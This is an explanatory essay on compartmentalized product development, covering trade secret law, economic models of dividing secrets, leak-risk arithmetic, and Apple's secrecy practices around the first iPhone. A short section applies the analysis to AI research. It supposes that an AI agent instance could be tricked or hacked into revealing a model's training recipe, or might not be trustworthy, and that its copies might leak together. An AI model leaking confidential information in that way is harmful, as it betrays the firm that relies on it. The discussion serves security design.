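# Compartmentalized product development in technology firms: its costs, its leaks, and what it shows about dividing work among AI agents

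## What compartmentalized development is and why firms use it

In compartmentalized product development, a firm divides knowledge of a product, or of the process that makes it, so that few of its employees know the whole. The best documented cases among technology firms are Apple, which separates its teams, and computer chip makers. A bakery provides a smaller, simpler example.

Bimbo Bakeries USA makes Thomas' English Muffins, whose selling point is their "nooks and crannies" texture. In a 2010 lawsuit, the company said it had split the secret of that texture into several pieces: the basic recipe, the moisture of the mixture, the equipment and the baking method. Many employees knew one or more pieces, but only seven people knew every step, according to RealClearMarkets' account of the court papers, *A Man with Muffin Secrets, But No Job with Them* (2010). Managers spoke of sharing information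 on a "need-to-know basis" and called the recipe manuals code books.

One of the seven, a senior vice president named Chris Botticella, accepted a job with the rival baker Hostess. Bimbo sued, with about $500 million in yearly sales at stake, and a federal judge in Philadelphia temporarily blocked the move, according to ABC News' *Thomas' English Muffins' Nooks-and-Crannies Knowledge to Remain Secret for Now*. Botticella argued that his confidentiality agreement bound him only while Bimbo employed him. CBS News noted that he also had access to the code books for other Bimbo products, so he could have taken more than one secret. In July 2010 an appeals court upheld the order, partly because of sensitive files opened from his laptop in his last days at the company, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Court* (2010).

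Most of the subject's terms apply to this case. *Compartmentalization* means dividing information among people, teams or software agents so that each holds only part of it. *Need-to-know* is the rule that people get access only to what their own task requires. A *recipe* is the full set of steps, settings and materials needed to reproduce a product, a manufacturing process or a trained AI model. An *integrator* is a person, team, firm or agent that must see how the parts fit together, as Botticella and the other six did. A *supplier* is an outside firm that provides parts, equipment, data or services and learns some of the secret by doing so, as a company that built ovens to Bimbo's specification would. An *agent instance*, which has no counterpart in a bakery, is one running copy of an AI model with its own instructions, tools and context (the text it is working from).

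An employee who knew only the moisture level had little to offer Hostess, while Botticella knew all the pieces. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who know that much, but it can't easily reduce it to zero, because somebody has to make the pieces work together.

The rules are mundane in practice. *Access restrictions* keep people out of certain rooms or documents, and *handling procedures* govern what people may do with sensitive information once they have it. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, takes this distinction from the management researcher Hannah. It also draws on Liebeskind, whose 1996 work is a common starting point on the topic. Her example is an employee who must work in one part of the premises, stay out of the others, report to certain colleagues and not talk to certain others.

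### Why firms keep secrets when they could patent

A patent gives its owner the legal right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for making the technical details public (National Science Board, *Intellectual Property Measures in Context*, 2026). Searle's review for the British government's Intellectual Property Office, *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets* (2021), gives the internationally agreed definition of a trade secret: the information must be secret, have reasonable protection, and derive value from its secrecy. The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to disclose or register anything, and the protection has no expiry date.

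Trade secret law gives weaker protection than a patent, because a rival may use the secret after discovering it independently or after buying the product and working out how it was made. The law also requires owners to take reasonable steps to protect the secret, which gives firms a legal motive for need-to-know rules. A company that shared the secret with every employee would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken such steps.

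Firms have even more reason to choose secrecy over patents for manufacturing processes. A firm can buy a competitor's product and inspect it for infringement, but it normally can't inspect the competitor's factory. If it patents a process, it publishes its method and then has trouble finding out who uses it. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) quotes a researcher at a chemical company who said that if a process is difficult to police, "we'll take a second look before patenting." An executive in the same industry wondered whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

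Those remarks come from interviews that accompanied the best-known survey on the question. In 1994 Cohen and his co-authors mailed a questionnaire to the managers of 3,240 industrial research laboratories in the United States and received 1,478 answers, a response rate of 54% after excluding laboratories that should not have been in the sample. They asked each manager to give the percentage of the laboratory's innovations for which each method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage over the previous three years. The methods included patents, secrecy, lead time (being first to market and staying ahead), and strength in manufacturing or in sales and service.

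Secrecy and lead time tied as the most effective ways to protect new products, each working for just over 50% of innovations on average, and patents ranked last among the major methods. For new processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective. The industry results fit the two cases that dominate the literature on compartmentalization fairly well. Semiconductor firms ranked secrecy first for their products, and makers of computers and of communications equipment ranked lead time first. A computer maker hides an unannounced product to protect its lead, while a chipmaker hides a process that it hopes to use for years.

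The most common reason managers gave for not patenting their most recent unpatented invention was that rivals could legally invent around the patent, and 24% named disclosure as the main reason. The two reasons compound each other, because a patent that rivals can invent around gives them useful information without stopping them.

The measure counts innovations regardless of their value, so patents could protect a tenth of a firm's inventions but most of their total value. The ranking may also depend on time and place. Secrecy ranked first or second for products in none of 33 matched industries in a comparable 1983 survey, but in 24 of them in the 1994 survey. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the increase. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods.

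Newer surveys agree on the order of secrecy and patents, at least in the United States and Europe. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used Census Bureau data for 2008 to 2015, from a survey that went to more than 40,000 firms a year. Among information technology firms 67% called trade secrets at least somewhat important, against 44% for utility patents (the ordinary patents on inventions). Trade secrets ranked higher in every other sector as well, including the life sciences. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* has figures for 2022, covering US companies that performed or funded at least $50,000 of research and development. These are the percentages that called each form of protection "very important":

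| Companies | Trade secrets | Utility patents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5 | 28.1 |
| Computer and electronic products | 56.3 | 37.0 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 48.9 | 31.1 |
| Software publishers | 45.0 | 16.2 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Companies with 25,000 or more employees | 66.7 | 58.3 |

Neither of these surveys asked about lead time, so they update only half of the 1994 finding. They also suggest that firms don't treat secrecy simply as an alternative to patents. The gap between the two narrows among the largest companies, which value both. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms that care about one form of protection tend to care about the others, and that firms with patents carry out about 91% of research and development. IP-Watch (2017) reported that a study by the EU's intellectual property office, based on data from 24 member states,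 also found that innovating firms often use patents and secrecy together. Some chemical firms patent certain elements of a single invention and keep others secret.

This evidence shows why firms have secrets, but it is very little help in judging whether they should hide them from their own staff. Cohen and colleagues had no data on the laboratories' internal secrecy policies, and a manager who rates secrecy "very important" may run a sealed-off project or just ask everyone to sign a form.

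### Secrecy between colleagues

The most common measures firms use to protect information are meant to keep it from outsiders. In a survey of all kinds of US companies for 2018, 10.2% called nondisclosure agreements very important and 3.3% said so of utility patents, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*. A nondisclosure agreement forbids people to pass on what they learn, but it doesn't limit how much they learn.

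A firm can keep secrets from outsiders while sharing information freely among its employees. Google guards its search algorithm, but two of its former executives, Eric Schmidt and Jonathan Rosenberg, described a default of sharing "virtually everything" with employees, including information on just about every upcoming product. A compartmentalized firm also restricts what its employees can share with each other. In their book *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey describe secrecy as creating boundaries both around knowledge and between those who have it and those who don't. The second kind of boundary can separate people who work in the same office.

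The usual argument for compartmentalizing development is that employees take what they know with them when they leave. *Knowledge protection in firms* cites research on the founders of the 500 fastest-growing private companies in the United States in 1989, the vast majority of whom had adapted ideas from their previous jobs. This shows how readily people reuse ideas from former employers, but not that compartmentalization would have stopped them or that those employers lost much.

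Costas and Grey offer a less flattering explanation, that things often acquire value because they are secret and that organizations with an ingrained culture of secrecy hide more than they need to. If they are right, a successful firm's strict compartmentalization is poor evidence that the practice does more good than harm.

Apple compartmentalizes development mostly to keep products secret until they are announced. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the company divided big projects into small teams and told employees not to fraternize with other groups. Later accounts describe locked-off rooms that served the same purpose. A launch secret consists of a few facts, such as that the product exists, what it looks like and when it comes out. One person with a photograph can reveal much of it, even if they know little about the rest of the design. The secrecy is only needed until the day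 of the announcement.

A chipmaker's process recipe is a different kind of secret. It is long and stays valuable while factories run the process, and a single setting is worth little to a rival who lacks the others. Dividing up the information should help most with this kind of secret, because a thief has to collect many pieces.

Protecting clients is a different reason to compartmentalize. Staff at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories told researchers that client confidentiality always came before protecting technical information, which the researchers had expected to be the most closely guarded. The staff did not generally expect other leading technology firms to spy on them, but they worked for government agencies and banks whose information they could not risk losing. Because this information belongs to someone else and leaking a single record can do the damage, it makes sense to separate the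 work for different clients rather than the parts of a design.

### The question about AI agents

The recipe for a trained AI model looks more like a manufacturing process than a launch date, since it consists of many choices about data, settings and the order of training steps. If AI systems do the research that produces such a recipe, could a company split the work so that no single agent instance ever holds the whole recipe, and what would it lose by doing so? The company might want this because an outsider could trick or hack an instance into revealing what it knows, or because it does not fully trust the instances themselves. An *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results, could easily end up in Botticella's position. Splitting the work would lead to *coordination cost*, the time, effort or quality lost when people or agents must align work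 that they cannot fully see. It would also lead to *duplicated effort*, work done twice because one group does not know what another has done or because a company sets groups to compete. Coordination cost in particular should rise with *interdependence*, the degree to which the right choice in one part of a design depends on choices made in another. Research on AI models may well be highly interdependent, in which case the employees' experience of divided work is as much a reason for caution as an example to follow.

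### What kinds of evidence exist

Economists and management scholars have developed theories about the benefits and drawbacks of dividing a secret. Former employees have described working at compartmentalized firms, and courts and security investigators have documented leaks. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed firms. Experimenters have given groups of people, and recently groups of AI agents, tasks in which each member has only part of the information.

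Apart from theory and experiments, the evidence depends on what secretive organizations reveal. Searle writes that firms are reluctant to describe their trade secret strategy, or even to admit that they have secrets, and that they have a further reason to keep quiet about thefts, which can damage their reputation. Interviews reach few people. Lawsuits provide details that no survey would, but many disputes settle before they reach court, and those that do reach court are not typical. Searle calls the evidence base weak, and *Knowledge protection in firms* says that "very little is known about how secrecy is implemented in practice".

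Gaps in the record make it hard to tell whether compartments work. A leak is usually recorded because somebody noticed it, and companies are better at noticing a copied file or a sudden move to a competitor than a number an employee remembered. A project with no recorded leak may have had effective compartments, an undetected thief, or nothing that anyone wanted. Nobody can therefore compute a leak rate for compartmentalized projects from these records or compare it with the rate for open ones.

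The muffin case has the same defect. It became public because a man took a job with a competitor and his employer sued. The description of the divided secret and the seven people comes from the employer's own filings, and the employer had a strong incentive to describe its protections as strict because it had to convince the court that it had guarded the secret carefully.

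## Theory: what dividing a secret should gain and cost

Because we can't tell from leak records how often compartments work, the case for them rests heavily on theory. Most of that theory concerns an employee who could take a secret to a rival or use it to start a rival firm. The owner of the secret has to decide how many people to tell and how much each of them should know.

### Rules, pay and isolation

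Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, sorted the methods firms use to keep secrets into three classes: rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation. She concluded that using them is "both difficult and costly", so a firm has to weigh the cost of each.

Rules about where employees may go and whom they may talk to are hard to enforce because the knowledge is in people's heads and a firm can't listen to every conversation. According to Baldwin and Henkel's *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (2015), American law in the nineteenth century protected an employer's documents and equipment but not what departing workers remembered. The rules also hinder the creation of new knowledge, which often comes out of the conversations they forbid.

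Compensation schemes make it expensive for employees to leave. *Knowledge protection in firms* lists several methods from Liebeskind's work, including share ownership, stock options and pensions that pay out only after years of service, and promotions spread over a career. The firm can't tell which employees a rival could tempt, so it has to pay everyone who knows the secret. Irénée du Pont, who made gunpowder in the early nineteenth century, refused to match the wages that other mills offered his workers. He wrote to a competitor that more than twenty others knew just as much and would expect the same money.

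Structural isolation, or compartmentalization proper, keeps people apart so that they never learn enough to be a danger. Liebeskind's example is Michelin, which in the 1960s had a monopoly on the knowledge needed to make high-quality steel-belted radial tires. The company made the belts in one process and the tires in another, and it did not rotate employees between the two. Only a handful of very senior managers knew the entire process. This made the company less flexible, since it could not move a belt maker to the tire line when that line was short-staffed. People who had never seen the other process were also unlikely to suggest improvements that involved both.

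Isolation also makes the other methods cheaper. If only five people know enough to hurt the firm, it only has to monitor those five and pay them to protect its secrets.

### Who should know what

Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, formally models the trade-off between efficiency and secrecy. An owner has knowledge that employees need to bring a product to market. If the owner tells all of them everything, they work more efficiently, but a rival can get the secret by hiring any one of them. If the owner divides the task and tells each employee only what their part requires, the firm loses some efficiency, but the secret is harder for a rival to get. The model assumes that employees are purely self-interested and that the law protects the secret only weakly.

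Under these assumptions, a firm can profit from limiting what its employees know, even though this makes it less efficient. It profits most when the lost efficiency is small and competition is moderate. This is probably because a rival in a very competitive market would earn too little from the secret to bid much for the employee, and a firm facing very weak competition would lose little if a rival had the secret.

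Rønde also found that a firm does better to give its employees different information than to give some of them more than others. Suppose a recipe has two halves and the firm has two employees. A rival must hire both if each knows one half, but only one if that employee knows the whole recipe. This result is hard for real firms to apply, because integrators by definition know more than their colleagues.

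There is some evidence that firms respond to the trade-off in practice. American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthens the protection of secrets, in different years. Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach (2025), in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms*, used these dates to study how firms changed once the law protected them better. They measured the share of a firm's sites that were part of its enterprise management system, the software through which sites share data. After the law changed, firms added more of their sites to the system, and their internal information and decisions improved. The effect was stronger for firms that had more to lose from a leak. Apparently the fear of leaks had kept these firms from sharing information that their own managers could have used. Sharing business data between sites is very different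 from telling an engineer a secret process, though, so the study supports the direction of Rønde's trade-off but does not measure its size in development work.

Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, examined how rank can protect a firm's knowledge. In a tall hierarchy, the people at the bottom are far from the source of that knowledge and see little of it. They also specialize in working for their immediate superior, which makes them loyal. Rajan and Zingales predicted large, steep hierarchies with promotion by seniority in industries that depend on physical capital, such as machinery. In industries that depend on what people know, they predicted flat hierarchies with "up-or-out" promotion, under which employees who fail to rise must leave. A structure that protects a chip factory's secrets may therefore suit a research laboratory badly.

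A hierarchy gives the people at the top more information than everyone else, an arrangement Rønde found less profitable. Much of the disagreement between the two models is about loyalty. In Rønde's model, employees always go to the highest bidder, while in the hierarchy model they grow attached to the firm as they specialize. Anyone applying either model has to decide which description fits the people or machines in question.

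### Trust and the number of people who know

Baldwin and Henkel allowed for both kinds of employee. In their model, N people need to know a secret, and each is trustworthy with probability t. The trustworthy never defect, and the rest defect whenever they would profit from it. The owner can't tell which people are trustworthy and can't rely on the courts. The secret is worth V to a firm with a monopoly. If a second firm gets it, the secret is worth only αV to each firm, where α is less than one half. There is no room for a third firm.

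The owner has three options, with these expected values:

- Trust everyone: [t^N + α(1 − t^N)]V. The term t^N is the chance that all N people are trustworthy.
- Sell a license to a competitor before hiring anyone: 2αV. The owner keeps one share of the market and charges the competitor for the other.
- Pay everyone to stay: (1 − Nα)V. Each person could get αV by defecting, so each must receive that much.

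If α is 0.1 and five people know the secret, selling a license brings in 0.2V and paying everyone leaves 0.5V. Trusting everyone is better than both if more than about 85% of people are trustworthy, and is worth 0.96V if 99% are. With eight people, paying them is no better than selling a license. With ten, the payments use up the whole value of the secret, which is the problem du Pont complained about.

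A lower N never hurts the owner and usually helps. N may include suppliers' staff. Barrera and Waldman (2019) argue that high-tech firms sometimes make an input themselves instead of buying it, because sharing proprietary information with a supplier raises the chance of a leak.

Dividing the secret into M equal parts, with N/M people on each, has the same effect as reducing N. If each part has its own separate value, N/M replaces N in the formulas. The owner gains more if the parts are *complements*, meaning they are worth more together than apart. Baldwin and Henkel measure this with β. At β = 0 a defector can profit from any part by itself, and at β = 1 no part is worth anything without all the others.

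Baldwin and Henkel's best illustration is porcelain. In the eighteenth century, the Elector of Saxony kept a European monopoly on it by imprisoning the inventor in a fortress at Meissen. When the inventor was near death, the Elector ordered him to teach one successor the formula for the paste and another the secrets of the glaze. Neither successor could set up a rival factory alone, and glazed porcelain was worth much more than either unglazed porcelain or glaze. Multinational companies seem to use the same principle. Baldwin and Henkel cite work by Zhao, who found that patents from subsidiaries in countries with weak legal protection were worth more when combined with the parent company's patents than with anyone else's.

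The model makes division look better than it is, because in it more parts always help the owner. Baldwin and Henkel leave out the cost of dividing the work, except to remark that one could add it as a fixed sum. They assume that no employee in the divided firm knows the whole, so the model has no integrators. They also assume that the firm sells only complete products and that outsiders can't attach parts of their own.

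IBM broke the last of these assumptions with its System/360 computer in the 1960s. Customers could add disk drives, tape drives and printers as separate units, so a rival needed to make only one of them. Engineers who knew how to build one became very valuable outside IBM, and many left for new competitors. Michelin, by contrast, did not sell steel belts separately from tires. A firm that divides work to protect a secret has to make sure no one can sell the pieces separately.

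### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. In particular, nobody has measured the 1% chance of a leak.

Suppose that 100 people each know a whole recipe, and that each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%.

Now the firm splits the recipe into four parts and gives each part to 25 people. The chance that a given part leaks is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. A rival needs all four, and the chance that all four leak is 0.222^4, or about 0.24%.

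But somebody has to put the parts together. The firm adds five integrators who know the whole recipe, and each of them also has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 4.9%. The recipe stays safe only if no integrator leaks and at least one of the four parts stays secret, so the chance of a full leak is 1 − (0.951 × 0.9976), or about 5%.

| Who knows what | Chance of a full leak |
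|---|---|
| 100 people know everything | 63% |
| Four parts, 25 people on each | 0.24% |
| Four parts, 25 people on each, plus five integrators | 5.1% |
| Eight parts, the same 100 people, plus five integrators | 4.9% |
| Four parts, 25 people on each, plus four integrators | 4.2% |

The integrators are fewer than 5% of the staff but account for about 95% of the risk. A firm with four parts would therefore gain almost nothing by dividing into eight, and would gain more by managing with one fewer integrator.

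The fall from 63% to 5% is still large. A team of five people who all knew everything would have about the same risk, so the firm has in effect added 100 workers with almost no loss of secrecy. It can also concentrate its protection on the five integrators. If better pay, vetting and monitoring cut their chance of leaking to 0.1% each, the total risk falls to about 0.7%. But integrators are the people a rival most wants to hire, as Hostess's offer to Botticella suggests, so their chance of leaking could just as well be higher than average.

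### Relaxing the assumptions

Leaks are often not independent. Baldwin and Henkel use the word *clan* for a group whose members all stay or all defect. When John Meriwether left the investment bank Salomon Brothers, six other managing directors followed him to his new firm. Suppose the 100 people in the example (leaving out the integrators) belong to 25 clans of four, with one member of each clan on each part, and each clan defects with a probability of 1%. Any clan that defects then has the whole recipe, so the chance of a full leak rises from 0.24% to 22%.

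Clans help the firm if it assigns each clan to a single part. With four clans of 25, one for each part, all four would have to defect for a full leak, and the chance of that is one in 100 million. No real firm is that safe, because other things connect the parts. If all four parts are stored on one server and an intruder has a 1% chance of getting into it, the chance of a full leak is at least 1%, however loyal the staff are. Copies of a single AI model may resemble a clan with a member on every part, if whatever makes one copy leak would make the others leak too.

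A competent rival's engineers may also be able to infer the missing parts. The 0.24% figure holds only if three parts of the recipe are useless without the fourth. If any three parts are enough to work out the last one, the chance of a full leak is 3.7%. If any two are enough, it is 22%, and if any one is enough, it is 63%, the same as if the recipe had not been divided. The protection depends on how much the rival already knows, which the firm can only guess. It should also weaken over time as the rest of the industry catches up.

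Partial leaks can be valuable too. Dividing the recipe limits how much each person can give away, but it doesn't make a leak less likely. 100 people still know a piece each, and there is still a 63% chance that at least one of them talks. Baldwin and Henkel's β can be used to calculate the average share of the recipe's value that a rival gains. If each part is worth a quarter of the whole on its own (β = 0), the average is 22%, compared with 63% for the undivided recipe. If half of the value depends on having everything, it is 11%, and if all of it does, it is 0.24%. This calculation assumes that the four parts are equally valuable, which favors the firm. Division protects much less when one fact holds most of the value, as with the appearance of an unannounced phone.

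The last assumption makes division look worse than it is, because the leaked parts must all reach the same rival to reveal the whole secret. If there are three rivals and each of the four parts leaks to just one of them, chosen at random, the chance that all four reach the same one is 1 in 27. That would cut 0.24% to about 0.01%. But a rival can deliberately collect the parts, and information posted publicly reaches every rival at once. The correction doesn't apply to integrators, because each of them can take the complete recipe to a single buyer.

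So the 0.24% is sensitive to these assumptions, and the true figure could be a hundred times higher. The 5% from the integrators is less sensitive because it doesn't depend on anyone combining the parts. It depends mainly on how many integrators there are and how far the firm can trust them.

### Interfaces and interdependence

Counting the pairs of parts that might have to fit together gives a simple estimate of how much coordination a project needs. A project with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible interface. Four parts have up to 6 interfaces and eight parts have up to 28, so doubling the number of parts more than quadruples the number of possible interfaces. At each interface, two teams may need to agree on something without telling each other everything.

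This count is only an upper limit. A phone's camera lens has almost nothing to do with its charger, so the two teams may never need to meet. Baldwin and Henkel describe the ideal case, in which the designers of one part need to know only the rules for the interface and nothing about the inside of the other part. At the opposite extreme, every decision depends on every other, so everybody needs access to everything and the firm can't divide the work. The cost therefore depends more on how interdependent the parts are than on how many there are.

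An example with two parts shows why. Suppose that a porcelain factory has one team for the paste and another for the glaze, and each is considering a new formula. A glaze has to suit the clay beneath it, because it cracks if the two shrink by different amounts as they cool. These are invented scores for the quality of the finished cup:

| | Old glaze | New glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Old paste | 6 | 3 |
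| New paste | 4 | 10 |

The factory starts with the old paste and the old glaze, which together score 6. The paste team tries its new formula with the existing glaze, gets a 4 and drops the idea. The glaze team tries its new formula with the existing paste, gets a 3 and does the same. Both teams have tested carefully and drawn a reasonable conclusion, but the factory stays at 6 because it can reach 10 only by changing both formulas at once.

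If the paste and the glaze did not affect each other, each new formula would add or subtract the same amount whatever the other team did, so each team could find its best choice alone. Both factories have two parts and one interface, but secrecy loses four points in the factory where the paste and glaze interact and none in the other. The gap grows with the number of options. With ten pastes and ten glazes, independent teams need 20 tests between them, while interdependent teams may need to try all 100 combinations, which neither can do without the other's samples.

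The factory has several options, each with a drawback. It can keep the paste formula unchanged and tell the glaze team to work around it, which protects the secret but leaves the score at 6. The paste team can report how much its clay shrinks without revealing what is in it. This is often the best compromise, but it works only if the teams know in advance which number matters, and a rival might learn something from that number. Or the factory can let one person, an integrator, see both formulas, which increases the risk of a full leak.

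Interdependence therefore raises the risk of a leak as well as the cost of the work. In a pessimistic case, every pair of parts shares an interface, and the firm handles each interface by letting one more person see the whole recipe. Four parts then require six integrators, and eight parts require 28. If each integrator has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 6% with four parts to about 25% with eight. Integrators who each learned only the two parts they connect would pose less risk, but they could not solve a problem that involved three parts.

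Baldwin and Henkel use β to measure complementarity, which makes the parts of a secret worth little to a thief separately. A firm would like the parts to be complementary without also being interdependent, which would make them hard to design separately. That may not be possible, since parts that are worthless alone are often ones that someone had to fit closely together.

The historical cases avoid this problem because the process was known before it was divided. At Meissen one man had worked out the whole process before the Elector divided it, and Michelin split the manufacture of a tire it already knew how to make. Workers can carry out half of a known process without understanding the other half. Development can't avoid the problem this way, because developers still have to find out which choices depend on each other, and they may not know where to divide the work until they have nearly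 finished it. Meissen and Michelin are therefore better evidence for dividing production than for dividing research.

Coordination may also slow work down. Staff at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, for instance, complained more often about delays than about poor decisions.

### Parallel teams and duplicated effort

Duplicated effort depends on how similar the teams' tasks are, and it can occur even when the tasks don't depend on each other. If two secret projects both need a way to test batteries, and neither knows about the other, the firm pays for two test rigs. Repeated failures probably cost the firm more, because a team that abandons an approach usually has nothing to show the rest of the company, and the next team can't learn that the approach doesn't work.

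Some firms deliberately make teams compete, which can be sensible. If two teams work independently and each has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Secrecy between them might help by keeping one team from copying the other's assumptions, but it also prevents them from dividing up the possible approaches. If both choose the same obvious approach, and whether it works doesn't depend on either team's skill, the firm pays for two teams but still has only a 50% chance of success.

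## Apple: insiders' accounts of the regime and its costs

Apple used to leak badly. While its engineers were finishing the first Macintosh, the columnist John Dvorak published details of the machine, and even of conversations in team meetings, before many employees had heard them. In O'Reilly's *The Lack of Secrecy in the Early Apple*, a former colleague of Steve Jobs recalls how they tried to find the source. Jobs had the main conference room searched for hidden microphones, and they fed false information to a team member they suspected, but Dvorak never printed it. About ten years later, the colleague asked Dvorak who had been talking, and he said many people had.

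Dismissing one employee does little to stop leaks if many employees talk, but telling each of them less might help. By 2000 Apple's senior hardware executive, Jon Rubinstein, was telling Business Week that the company had "cells, like a terrorist organization" and that everything was need-to-know.

### How disclosure works

Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from the journalist Adam Lashinsky, who interviewed former employees for his book *Inside Apple*. In *This is how Apple keeps the secrets*, an extract from the book, Lashinsky (2012) reports that Apple hired many people into "dummy positions" and explained the work in detail only after they had joined. One engineer knew only that the job had something to do with the iPod. Bob Borchers, who marketed the early iPhone, remembered an orientation session at which half of the newcomers couldn't tell the others what they would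 be doing. The newcomers also learned that Apple would fire anyone who revealed a secret, even by accident.

Joining a team did not bring full access to its secrets either. Managers held information back from new members until they trusted them.

The central idea is *disclosure*. An employee is "disclosed" on a topic once the company has told them about it, and nobody may raise the topic in a meeting until they are sure everyone in the room is disclosed. It is hard to find out whether a colleague knows about a project without mentioning it. In a talk, Stanford eCorner's *Keeping Company Secrets* (2012), Lashinsky called the result an "awkward kabuki dance". For particularly secret projects, employees had to make an extra agreement not to tell even their spouses or children.

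Apple applied the same principle to its buildings. When a secret project began, carpenters put up walls and doors, frosted glass replaced clear windows, and badges that had opened an area the week before stopped working. Employees called the most restricted spaces *lockdown rooms*, and no information went in or out of them without a reason. Some employees could enter areas that their own bosses could not, and few people had ever seen the inside of the industrial design lab. Lashinsky described this as silos within silos. The company had no organization charts, only a directory that listed each person's group, manager and contact details.

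Only the people at the very top saw everything. Lashinsky met fairly senior engineers who had worked on the iPhone's hardware but did not know what its interface would look like until the day Apple announced the phone. Staff often gathered in the cafeteria to watch product announcements because they too were seeing the products for the first time.

Apple later added staff who worked only on secrecy. The Outline's *Leaked recording* describes a 2017 internal briefing at which David Rice, the director of global security, said his department placed members of a group called Secrecy Program Management in some product teams to help them keep secrets. Hallways and the lobby were "red zones" where employees should not talk about work. Rice also tried to correct employees who thought the rules were stricter than they were. Employees could complain to outsiders about a bad boss, disclose their own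 salary, or report something illegal to the police. The firm limits covered unreleased products and services and their release dates. A secrecy specialist who sits with a team presumably learns what it is making, so each one slightly increases the number of people who could leak it.

### What Apple hopes to gain

Apple's main reason for this secrecy is publicity. At Borchers's orientation, the head of security said coverage of a surprise launch was worth millions of dollars. Phil Schiller, the head of marketing, compared a launch to a film's opening weekend and liked to sketch the spike in attention. Early news of a product also gives competitors time to respond and leads customers to put off buying the current model. Apple said that expectations of a new phone had hurt iPhone sales in the summer of 2011, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, gave a similar explanation for weak sales in 2017.

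Critics doubt that the effect is large. The Outline's *Apple's needless cult of secrecy* replied to Cook that Apple had released a new iPhone every fall since 2011, so customers knew one was coming whether or not anything leaked. That only partly answers him, because someone who expects a slightly better phone may decide to wait only after reading that it will have a completely new screen. In *Apple*, the blogger Anil Dash (2009) argued more convincingly that the main facts about most of Apple's big announcements had come out days or weeks beforehand, and that the press covered the announcements heavily anyway because the products were appealing and Apple put on a good show.

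Even if Apple is right about publicity, it would get the same benefit if employees knew everything and told no one. Restricting what employees know therefore helps only by preventing leaks. Nobody outside the company can say how many leaks this prevents, although Rice told the 2017 briefing that in the previous year more leaks had come from Apple's campuses than from its supply chain.

### The first iPhone

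The best evidence for the rules on any one project is Scott Forstall's testimony at the 2012 trial of Apple's patent suit against Samsung. Forstall, who ran the iPhone's software, described how the work began in 2004. According to AppleInsider's *Scott Forstall describes iOS development challenges in Samsung trial*, Jobs told him that he could take anyone in the company for the interface team but could not hire outsiders. Forstall told the best engineers he could find that he couldn't say what the project was or who their boss would be, only that they would give up nights and weekends for years. The team worked on a locked floor with cameras and badge readers. Mangalindan (2012) wrote in *19 incredible Apple secrets revealed in court* that its members hung up a "Fight Club" sign, after the film in which the club's first rule is not to talk about it.

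Some recruits had less than a day to decide. Brian Merchant, in his 2017 book *The One Device*, describes how two managers walked into the office of Andre Boule, who had been at Apple for a few months, and asked him to join that day. When he asked for time to think, they refused. Boule said yes, but others preferred to keep the jobs they understood.

*Apple v. Samsung day 2* (The Next Web, 2012) describes the ban on hiring outsiders as a secrecy measure. The ban also contributed to delays in other products. Forstall testified that Apple postponed them to staff the team, according to Computerwoche's *Trial with Samsung reveals Apple's 7-inch iPad vision, 'Purple Project'*. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, since Apple wanted its best people on the phone, but it could have taken fewer of them from other products if it had been free to recruit elsewhere.

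Colleagues disliked being left behind. Andy Grignon, the senior engineer for the iPhone's radios, recalled that after one weekend, doors had appeared across common areas that everybody had used. He said that watching the most admired engineers disappear behind them "feels bad".

### Walls inside the project

Grignon is one of the main sources for *The Moon Mission*, a chapter from a 2013 book by the journalist Fred Vogelstein, published by Macmillan. The chapter contains the clearest technical examples of the problems compartmentalization caused.

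The engineers who designed the phone's electronics were not allowed to see its software. When they needed software to test a circuit, Apple gave them substitute code. The software engineers tested with a simulator of the hardware. A substitute reproduces only the behavior somebody thought to include, so testing with one tends to miss faults nobody expected. Vogelstein does not trace any particular fault to this practice, and secrecy was not the only reason for the simulator, since the chips did not exist until 2006.

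The second example is more convincing. In the months before Jobs announced the phone in January 2007, its Samsung processor and Infineon cellular radio did not communicate reliably. Phone makers did not ordinarily have this problem, but Apple's secrecy had kept the two suppliers from working together. Finding the cause took up much of the last four months, and Grignon said it almost brought the program to a halt. Apple eventually flew engineers from both companies to its headquarters to work on the fault.

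This is the porcelain factory's problem in a real product. Each supplier could test its own chip carefully, but the fault was in how the two chips worked together. The separation used up months of Apple engineers' time before Apple had to end it. Apple still announced the phone on schedule, though Jobs had to give his demonstration in a fixed order to keep the unfinished phone from crashing. Apple had never built a phone before, so an open project might also have struggled with the radio, but probably not for so long.

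Apple deceived other suppliers outright. One engineer said it had fake circuit diagrams and product designs, and the makers of the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips believed they were supplying a new iPod until the day of the announcement. A supplier that thinks its chips are going into a music player can't warn its customer about problems that occur only in phones.

Two of the software engineers did not remember secrecy as a great burden when interviewers asked them about it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Kocienda and Richard Williamson, part 2* (2018). Williamson, a manager, said he seldom had to keep quiet because the people he worked and socialized with all knew the secret. He was also one of the few who carried a prototype, and he admitted that he had not hidden it from his wife and that his children had played with it. Kocienda, who wrote the keyboard software, thought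 the team had enough people with enough different skills to manage by itself.

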